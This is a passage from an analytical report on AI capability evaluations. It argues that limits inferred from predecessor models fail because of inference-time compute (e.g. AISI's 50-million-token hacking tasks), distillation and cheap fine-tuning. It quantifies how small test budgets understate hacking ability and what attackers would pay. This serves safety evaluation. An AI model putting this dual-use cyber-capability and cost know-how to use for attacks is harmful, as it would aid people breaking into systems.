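The rule is most plausible when the successor is trained from the same base model with a modest amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks need no tools, and pretraining covered similar material. It becomes unreliable when any of these conditions doesn't hold. A new base model may solve problems that the old one couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Trained agents exceeded the bound when they used tools, and the small models trained by Zhang and colleagues exceeded it on problems longer than any in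 their pretraining data.

A little help from a stronger model can also break the bound. In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems that the student solved rarely or not at all. The student learnt from these solutions before further reinforcement learning, and the process was repeated over three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas it fell slightly under reinforcement learning alone. A developer who applies the bound therefore has to know that nobody will train the model on such solutions, which is hard to guarantee once the weights are public.

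Even where the bound should hold, 256 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 17% of training groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of correct answers to reinforce. The developer needs about 4,800 failures in a row on each task to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of groups would contain a correct answer. Even then, training on easier tasks might teach the model to solve the hard one.

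Long tasks make the problem worse. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models problems of adjustable size, such as adding up a list of *n* numbers. The probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with size. Leaving out the floor in their full formula and assuming near-certain success on the smallest problems, it is

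*p*(*n*) ≈ e^(−*n*/*ν*)

where *ν* measures the model's capability. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, *ν* was about 26. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success would then need about 19 attempts with 50 numbers, 130 with 100 numbers and 5,800 with 200. Addition is very different from hacking into a network, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. But if success on agent tasks falls in a similar way, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, and each attempt also takes longer.

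Suppose an agent writes a million tokens per attempt. Testing it 256 times on each of 100 tasks takes 25.6 billion tokens and a fresh copy of the target system for each attempt. With 4,800 attempts per task, the total is 480 billion tokens, more than twice the most that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have written during all of its reinforcement learning. A developer with that much compute to spare would learn more by training the predecessor on similar tasks and testing the result.

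## How capability depends on inference-time compute

Users can use more compute on a task by having the model make hundreds of attempts, but most will let it work for longer instead. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers. An agent can take more steps, such as running a command, reading the result and trying something else. Both are serial inference, because all the tokens go into one continuous attempt. In parallel inference, the model makes several separate attempts and some rule picks an answer from them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method in between, where a program scores unfinished attempts, abandons the weak ones and gives the remaining tokens to the rest.

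A model that misinterprets the problem early in a serial attempt can recover only if it detects the error. Parallel attempts each start afresh, but they split the token budget, so each may run out of tokens before it finishes a long task.

### Why a way to check answers matters

Parallel attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one succeeded. A majority vote works when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer will almost always win the vote, but a perfect checker would find a right answer among 20 attempts about 99% of the time.

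Imperfect checkers limit what extra attempts can achieve. If 1% of attempts are right, and a checker passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers it passes are right, however many attempts the model makes. When the checker is another model that scores each answer, more attempts can make the result worse. Hariri and colleagues cite work in which picking the highest score increasingly selected answers that exploited flaws in the scoring.

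An attacker trying to break into a computer can check very reliably whether an attempt succeeded, because the login either works or it doesn't. Someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to find out that a step has failed, and may not learn why.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a paper mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are correct. Six models could submit answers to each task repeatedly, with or without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

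### A score is one point on a curve

Performance depends on the token budget, so the full result of a test is a curve of score against tokens. If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops the model, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. These curves often look straight on a logarithmic token axis, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points.

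A straight line of this kind is weak evidence that a model thinks better when it thinks for longer. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, o1's curve is hard to distinguish from the curve for brute force, in which a model keeps trying until an attempt works.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a way to make the comparison. They used tasks that have no perfect solution, such as packing shapes tightly, and rated the best solution so far at each budget with Elo, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of having the better solution. If one side makes *n* independent attempts with a model and the other makes *m* with the same model, every attempt is equally likely to be the best. The first side therefore has odds of *n* to *m*, which gives it a lead of

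400 × log₁₀(*n* / *m*)

Making ten times as many independent attempts adds 400 points on any task. Liu and colleagues compared this rate with the progress of four commercial agents on 14 problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents improved faster than this rate at first. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than this rate in results pooled across the problems, so starting over would have been a better use of the tokens.

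Splitting a token budget across a few sessions can work better than using one long session or many short ones. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to finding a better solution in about 82% and 89% of comparisons. An evaluator who tries only one long run, or only many short ones, may therefore underestimate an agent. But the best human contestants in programming contests kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off, so some of these plateaus are probably limits of current agents.

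### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators of hacking ability had some reason to use small compute budgets, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors and soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how that changed. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of action and response). AISI used software that condensed an agent's earlier work so that it could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Irregular did something similar.

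The newer models gained more than the older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the tasks, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the budget. An average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few.

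AISI acknowledges that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them. The comparison between older and newer models is more informative because both used the same type of software.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget using "cost per success", the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high on a tiny budget, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as more tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop for someone who wants many successes cheaply, but it is too early for a safety test, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay more for a single success.

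### From a failing score to a dangerous one

AISI illustrates the risk with a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or 4.64 doublings, so the 25 extra points amount to about 5.4 per doubling:

score = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

Suppose a score of 20% counts as dangerous. The model needs another 15 points, which takes 2.8 doublings, so it crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would record 17.5% and might report that the model was below the threshold. At 1 million tokens the line has reached zero, so the evaluator would probably see no successes.

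The crossing point depends on the shape of the curve. If the log-odds rise steadily instead of the percentage, the same two scores put the crossing at about 22 million tokens. Both estimates are well within the budget that AISI used. Scaling AISI's costs of $10 and $60 for a 50-million-token run gives very roughly $3 to $17 for 14 million tokens, so less than $20 of compute could make the difference between a reassuring result and a dangerous one.

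### Longer tasks and newer models

AISI later extended the work to other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow, and added earlier results from two sets of cyber tasks. The gains on the five benchmarks varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Top of usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
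|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence that larger budgets would add little, because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual maximum and all six models were still improving when it ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who uses 1 million tokens would miss that gain, although many published tests already allow enough tokens to capture it.

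Small token budgets particularly affect results on long tasks. Using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. Longer tasks generally needed more tokens, though the amount varied a lot. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and week-long work would take billions. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, even if the agent could have finished them with more tokens. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

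Inference-time compute has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Both figures come from a fitted curve, so they are less certain than a direct count of solved tasks, but a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to the fitting alone.

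The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months, but this is only a rough indication because AISI fitted the two trends to different periods.

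The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see why. On every benchmark in this part of the analysis, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and on all except HealthBench they were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve. Token savings were less widespread. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

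Newer models also benefit from a different way of using the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total number of tokens, counting a success if any of the ten was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems, but splitting helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. An evaluator who keeps using the method that suited an older model may therefore underestimate a newer one.

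### How much of the reasoning gain comes from longer thinking

Longer thinking also explains much of the gain from reasoning training. Ord estimates that it accounted for most of the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MATH level 5, the newer model could use chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

The share from longer thinking was largest on Mock AIME, partly because Ord drew a straight line close to 0%, where a real curve has to bend. He says that longer thinking still accounts for the larger share with an S-shaped curve. The bigger weakness is that all his results come from one pair of models.

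Training accounts for only a small share of the gain, but a developer could not necessarily have found the gain by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens. According to Ord, reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of reasoning productively. An evaluator could therefore have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet a huge token budget and still learnt little about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capabilities.

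Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. From the charts that OpenAI published for o1, he estimates that 100 times as much thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that reading, a developer needs ten times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of about three times as much thinking. Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap when it took 1% of the training budget, but it becomes very expensive once its share is large. Ord therefore expects more future progress to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use of the model. His estimate relies on charts without numbers on the compute axis and mostly on one kind of mathematics test, so it may not apply to other tasks or to better training methods.

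Epoch AI accepts that the cost per use can be significant at first, but replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly, partly because smaller models catch up with older large ones. Ord's related analysis of costs covered only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show this fall in price. Epoch AI's point is the more worrying one for an inability argument, because a dangerous task that is too expensive for most attackers when a model comes out may become affordable later.

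The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has a different objection. Its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people also take longer over bigger tasks, so rising costs may only mean that models are doing more work. It proposes comparing a model's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task. Progress depends on longer thinking, in the sense that worries Ord, only if the model's cost rises relative to the person's. Redwood suspects that this did not account for most progress in 2025, although the post's graphs use invented data.

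Ord had also asked whether agents' costs were growing faster than their time horizons. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not increased as the models have improved. If that is right, attackers who can afford to hire a skilled person can easily afford to use the model.

### Where more compute stops helping

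Larger token budgets do not always help. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and using over 600 times as many added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the plateau may be due to gaps in the models' knowledge, the grading or the software. HealthBench is the closest of these benchmarks to giving biological advice, so the result is some evidence that token budgets matter less for such advice than for hacking. However, the models had no tools, and real users could look things up or tell the model what had happened.

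AISI also mentions METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not continue on all software tasks, which fits the near-flat result on SWE-Bench Pro. But some very long software projects seem to need enormous budgets. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

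Thinking for longer can make answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. Laber and colleagues cite several studies of mathematics and logic in which accuracy fell as the chain of reasoning grew, or rose at first and then fell. Many of AISI's curves cannot show this because they credit the best answer so far, so they never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the tests without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An attacker without a reliable way to check answers may therefore get less from a large budget than the curve implies.

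Cost can also be a barrier, but it is currently a low one for the tasks AISI tested. The non-expert attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template has up to $1,000, which would pay for about 100 average runs at 50 million tokens. Week-long tasks are harder to afford. At AISI's prices, a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200, and such a task might take several billion tokens and more than one attempt. A developer could reasonably argue that an amateur can't afford this, but would have to repeat the calculation whenever prices fall. The argument also would not apply to a government or a criminal group with more money.

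### What a small test budget does to premise 5

Premise 5 of the predecessor argument requires people to use the new model under the conditions of the test. Readers often can't tell from published results whether the token budgets match. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on their five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. Developers may keep better records of their safety tests than these ordinary benchmark reports provide, but an old score without a token budget is a poor basis for a claim about a new model.

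If the predecessor failed with 2 million tokens and users can use 50 million, the developer has not shown that even the predecessor can't do the task. Rerunning the test with more tokens would settle that question for the predecessor, but the developer could not assume the new model would gain the same amount, because models of different ages respond differently to extra tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model in AISI's study had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, compared with about 2 hours at the frontier. With 50 million, the horizons were about 4 hours and 14 hours. The gap grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5.

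Comparing two models at a small token budget can hide a difference in capability. Suppose a new model and its predecessor both score 5% with 2 million tokens, but with more tokens the predecessor levels off at 10% while the new model continues to 30%. A developer who tested only at the smaller budget would find them equally weak, even though an attacker with 50 million tokens would be three times as likely to succeed with the new model.

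## Distillation into smaller models

Reasoning training and large token budgets both add to a model's own compute, so a developer who looks for the extra compute can find it. Distillation adds very little, because most of the compute was already spent training another model. A small "student" trained on the outputs of a strong "teacher" can score far above other models of its size, even though its own training compute gives no reason to expect it.

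### Two ways to learn from a teacher

The older method trains a student to match the probability that its teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*). The probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image model may give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot.

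A network computes a number *z*ᵢ for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature *T* is normally 1. A confident teacher then gives most wrong answers a probability so close to zero that they barely affect the training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature. If the numbers for three answers are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at *T* = 1, but 57%, 27% and 16% at *T* = 4. The student learns by minimising

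loss = *w* × *T*² × H(*p*, *q*) + (1 − *w*) × H(*y*, *q*₁)

where H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ. For a given teacher, H is smallest when the student's probabilities *q* equal the teacher's probabilities *p*, both at temperature *T*. The second term compares the correct answer *y* with the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The factor *T*² stops the first term from losing influence as the temperature rises. The best results generally came from giving the correct answers a much lower weight than the teacher.

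On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from a larger network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They used the test itself to choose the size of the correction, which inflates the result, and recognising digits is very different from knowing biology. Still, a developer who removes a dangerous subject from the distillation data should not assume that the smaller model will learn nothing about it.

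For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. Matching probabilities therefore requires the teacher's probability for every possible token at each position in the text. The teacher's developer and anyone who has downloaded the teacher's weights can obtain these probabilities, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

The newer method needs only the text. The teacher writes out its reasoning and answer to a question *x*, and the student learns to predict what the teacher wrote, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, one token at a time:

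loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the objective of ordinary pretraining, applied to text from the teacher. The formula uses only that text, so the person training the student doesn't need the teacher's weights or its developer's cooperation. The student misses less than one might expect by learning from text instead of the teacher's probabilities, because each token is a random draw from those probabilities. If nobody filters the samples, the average loss over many of them is the same as the loss from matching the probabilities at *T* = 1. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), fine-tuning on the long reasoning of strong models has become the main way to pass reasoning on to small ones.

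### DeepSeek's students

The best-known student models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with a version of the model from partway through its training, sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. With some general examples added, the set had 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter programming. Creating the data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed.

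DeepSeek then used this set to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models that other companies had already released. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, although it expected that doing so would raise their scores substantially.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
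| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the finished model) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Even the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, and the independent retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues gave it almost the same score. But that score is a poor guide to the smallest student's ability in other subjects. DeepSeek built this student on a model that already specialised in mathematics, and it did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming.

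A small model can quickly catch up with a large one. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and by DeepSeek's own scores the 7-billion-parameter student clearly beat it in mathematics, roughly matched it in programming contests and trailed it by ten points in science. The student is about a fifth as large, counting only the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, but a developer who argued that it must therefore be weaker would have been right only about science.

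DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the student trained from the same base, and it also scored lower than the student on every other benchmark in the comparison.

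Training the student also took much less compute. Its examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and it was trained on them two or three times, for a total of about 13 billion tokens at most. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that comes to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The reinforcement learning could have taken up to about 20 times as much, if every answer had run to the length limit.

This comparison matters for testers who train a small model to find its limits. If they had used only reinforcement learning, they might have concluded that the 32-billion-parameter model could not score much above 50% on AIME, although distillation took it past 70%. Similarly, in Cai and colleagues' experiment, 20 solutions from a teacher raised a student's pass@256 above that of its base model.

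### A thousand examples

A large gain requires far fewer examples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and used one of Google's Gemini reasoning models to generate reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

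They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the conventionally trained version of the base model DeepSeek used for its 32-billion-parameter student. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of 1.01 in log-odds, more than the 0.87 gain that crossed the danger threshold in the worked example. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at the GPU price DeepSeek assumed.

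"Budget forcing", a method of controlling how long the model reasons, raised the AIME score further to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. The benefit levelled off after about six of these interventions, and suppressing the stop signal too often could send the model into a loop.

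Fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME's 30 problems from 8 correct answers to 15. Budget forcing raised it to 17, but those two extra answers could easily be chance. The improvement from fine-tuning is less likely to be chance, because the model also went from 84.0% to 92.6% on 500 competition problems.

Only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student can't have gained much by memorising answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it had already learnt to reason in pretraining and that the examples only activated this ability. If so, the predecessor argument fails at premise 1. However, sampling the original model up to 64 times and taking a majority vote did not match the student's performance. An evaluator would have needed to fine-tune the model on the right examples, since 1,000 chosen only for variety left the AIME score at 26.7%. Fine-tuning on all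 59,000 gave 53.3%, too close to the student's 50.0% to distinguish on a test of this size.

The recipe worked less well on small models. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of s1 at several sizes and found that the smaller ones repeated themselves more. They also compared the original examples with a second set in which DeepSeek-R1 had written longer reasoning. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on the longer set, repetition accounted for over 60% of its wrong answers on the 500 competition problems. In one case the model wrote "wait" 577 times and ran out of space before it gave an answer.

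Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, also found that student models with up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. These models did significantly better when the training examples mixed long and short reasoning, or came from both large and small teachers.

An inability argument should not rest on such failures, because some of them are easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues found that when models were caught in a loop, the signal to stop was among the five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of cases. Making that signal more likely shortened answers by up to half without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model also has 1.5 billion weights, and it learnt from long reasoning well enough to beat GPT-4o in mathematics. It was trained on hundreds of times as many examples and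 started from a model better suited to the task.

### Equal size and equal compute

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether the compute spent on distilling reasoning would have done more good elsewhere, a question that DeepSeek and Muennighoff and colleagues had not addressed in their comparisons. They had one teacher, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights whose reasoning can be switched on or off, answer the same questions both ways. They then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on either the short answers (ordinary instruction tuning) or the full reasoning, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. Since the teacher and the questions were the same, any difference between two students of the same size comes from the form of the answers.

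The table gives average scores from two of their comparisons. In the first, student models were trained on 1.3 million general examples and tested on open-ended mathematics questions. In the second, student models were trained on 300,000 mathematics examples and tested on open-ended questions about general subjects.

| Student size (weights) | Mathematics, short answers | Mathematics, reasoning | General tasks after mathematics training, short answers | General tasks after mathematics training, reasoning |
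|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

In the mathematics comparison, students trained on reasoning beat students of the same size trained on short answers at every scale. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning also beat a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. Across all same-size comparisons, training on reasoning gave the better result 70% of the time.

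The result changes when training compute is held equal instead. Reasoning is 5 to 20 times as long as a short answer, so training on it takes proportionally more compute. In open-ended mathematics, a student with 7 billion weights trained on short answers matched a 1.5-billion-weight student trained on reasoning, and took 1.6 times less compute to train. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-weight student trained on short answers needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-weight reasoning student with similar accuracy. For most tasks, then, someone with a fixed amount of compute would do better to train a larger student on short answers. Boizard and colleagues are less clear about students of 7 billion weights and above. In one passage they find short answers more efficient at every size for equal training compute, and in another they put reasoning ahead on open-ended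 tasks from 7 billion upward.

Small students trained on mathematical reasoning did much worse on general tasks than those trained on short answers to the same mathematics questions. Boizard and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the reasoning format rather than the subject. The gap almost disappeared in students with 14 billion weights. Students trained first on short answers and then on reasoning, which made up a quarter of the data, got most of the benefit of reasoning training with far less compute.

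These findings weaken the claim that distilling reasoning is always the best use of compute, but they do little to support a developer's inability argument. Both groups of students learnt from the same strong teacher, so the experiment compares two forms of distillation and is not evidence against distillation itself. The compute figures make sense only if they leave out pretraining, since a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much compute to pretrain as a 3-billion one on the same amount of text. Leaving it out is reasonable for somebody who downloads a finished base model, but a predecessor argument depends on pretraining compute. If both base models read the same amount of text, the 3-billion student beat a model with about 4.7 times as much pretraining compute, and a fourfold rule based on pretraining would miss a gain of that size.

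### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Distillation is one reason a capability that once needed a very large model soon becomes available in a smaller one. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor estimated at between about 3 and 60.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives both ends of this range. The lower figure is from Ho and colleagues, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The higher figure covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on an index of model capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted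 by the author's judgement of which levels are most informative gives a factor of 60.

The choice between these figures matters a great deal for the rules in developers' policies. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, it takes about 15 months to fall fourfold. At 16-fold a year it takes 6 months, and at 60-fold about 4. Anthropic's informal factors from 2024, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training, multiply to 8.4, which would mean 8 months. MIRI's author expected a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200, a range too wide for setting a testing interval.

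Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Reasoning training and distillation became widespread after Ho and colleagues' data end, and neither is pretraining. The higher estimate also measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Distillation is especially useful for catching up, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability. If a chart of this progress counts only a student's own compute, and the student is among the most efficient models on it, part of the apparent saving is compute that someone else used on the teacher.

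Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates of efficiency gains, each roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Two are for the compute needed to train a model, and the third is for the compute needed to run one. The post accepts the third and proposes that distillation is the main cause, because small models improve as the largest models they learn from improve. It questions the other two, arguing that better core algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, apart from the switch to the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size and data.

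The post checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the training cost seven years later. It attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the combined improvement is a factor of 100, or a little under 2 per year. The split is guesswork, and the author admits to no experience training language models. The example leaves out reasoning, so it can't refute a high estimate for recent years.

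Models with public weights give a more direct measure of how quickly others catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That delay is short for anyone hoping to keep a dangerous ability in the hands of a few companies, but the finding doesn't show how the two models got that close.

Distillation could have contributed. It takes little compute and needs only the teacher's outputs, and DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter base model shows that it can add a great deal to what reinforcement learning achieves alone. But the lag would look the same if the developers had used reinforcement learning with published methods, or more compute. Some distillation may even be accidental, because web pages used for pretraining can contain other models' answers, as DeepSeek's did. Estimating distillation's share would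 take training records, or an experiment that trained the same base model with and without a teacher's data and tested both versions on hacking. The experiments described here did not test hacking, and a record of a long attack may be harder for a student model to learn from than a solution to a mathematics problem.

### Premises 3 and 6

Premise 3 compares pretraining compute, which for a student leaves out most of the relevant compute. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain its teacher, so premise 3 would be true of the student and its base model but would give no information about the jump.

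Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total doesn't solve the problem. DeepSeek's six students had the same teacher and the same examples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%. Size explains much of that range within one family, but it is not a reliable limit across families, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama student.

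The teacher's test results are a better warning. None of DeepSeek's students matched DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, and s1 scored just below Gemini. A developer who knows that a teacher is dangerously good at hacking has reason to test its students thoroughly, however small they are. A teacher's poor results are weaker evidence that its students are safe, because someone can improve the students further with reinforcement learning.

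Premise 6, that nothing anyone does after release will raise the model's capability, is even harder to defend. After Meta released the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, and the fine-tuned model solved 50.4% of the AIME problems. Nobody testing Meta's model before its release could have fine-tuned it on those examples, because the teacher model did not yet exist.

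DeepSeek's fine-tuning would usually fall within the 1% of training cost that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for such improvements. The student models were fine-tuned on at most 13 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the pretraining data for any base model trained on more than 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion. The policy's cost limit was therefore high enough for this kind of distillation, but testers could distill only from the teacher models available to them at the time.

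A company that offers a model only through its own service can control who fine-tunes it, and can retest it when a stronger teacher appears. Once the weights are public, it can do neither. Other companies might restrict access to their best models or hide those models' reasoning, but they can't restrict a teacher whose weights are public. If the lag AISI measured persists, such a teacher will be only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking.

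## Cyber and biology results across model generations

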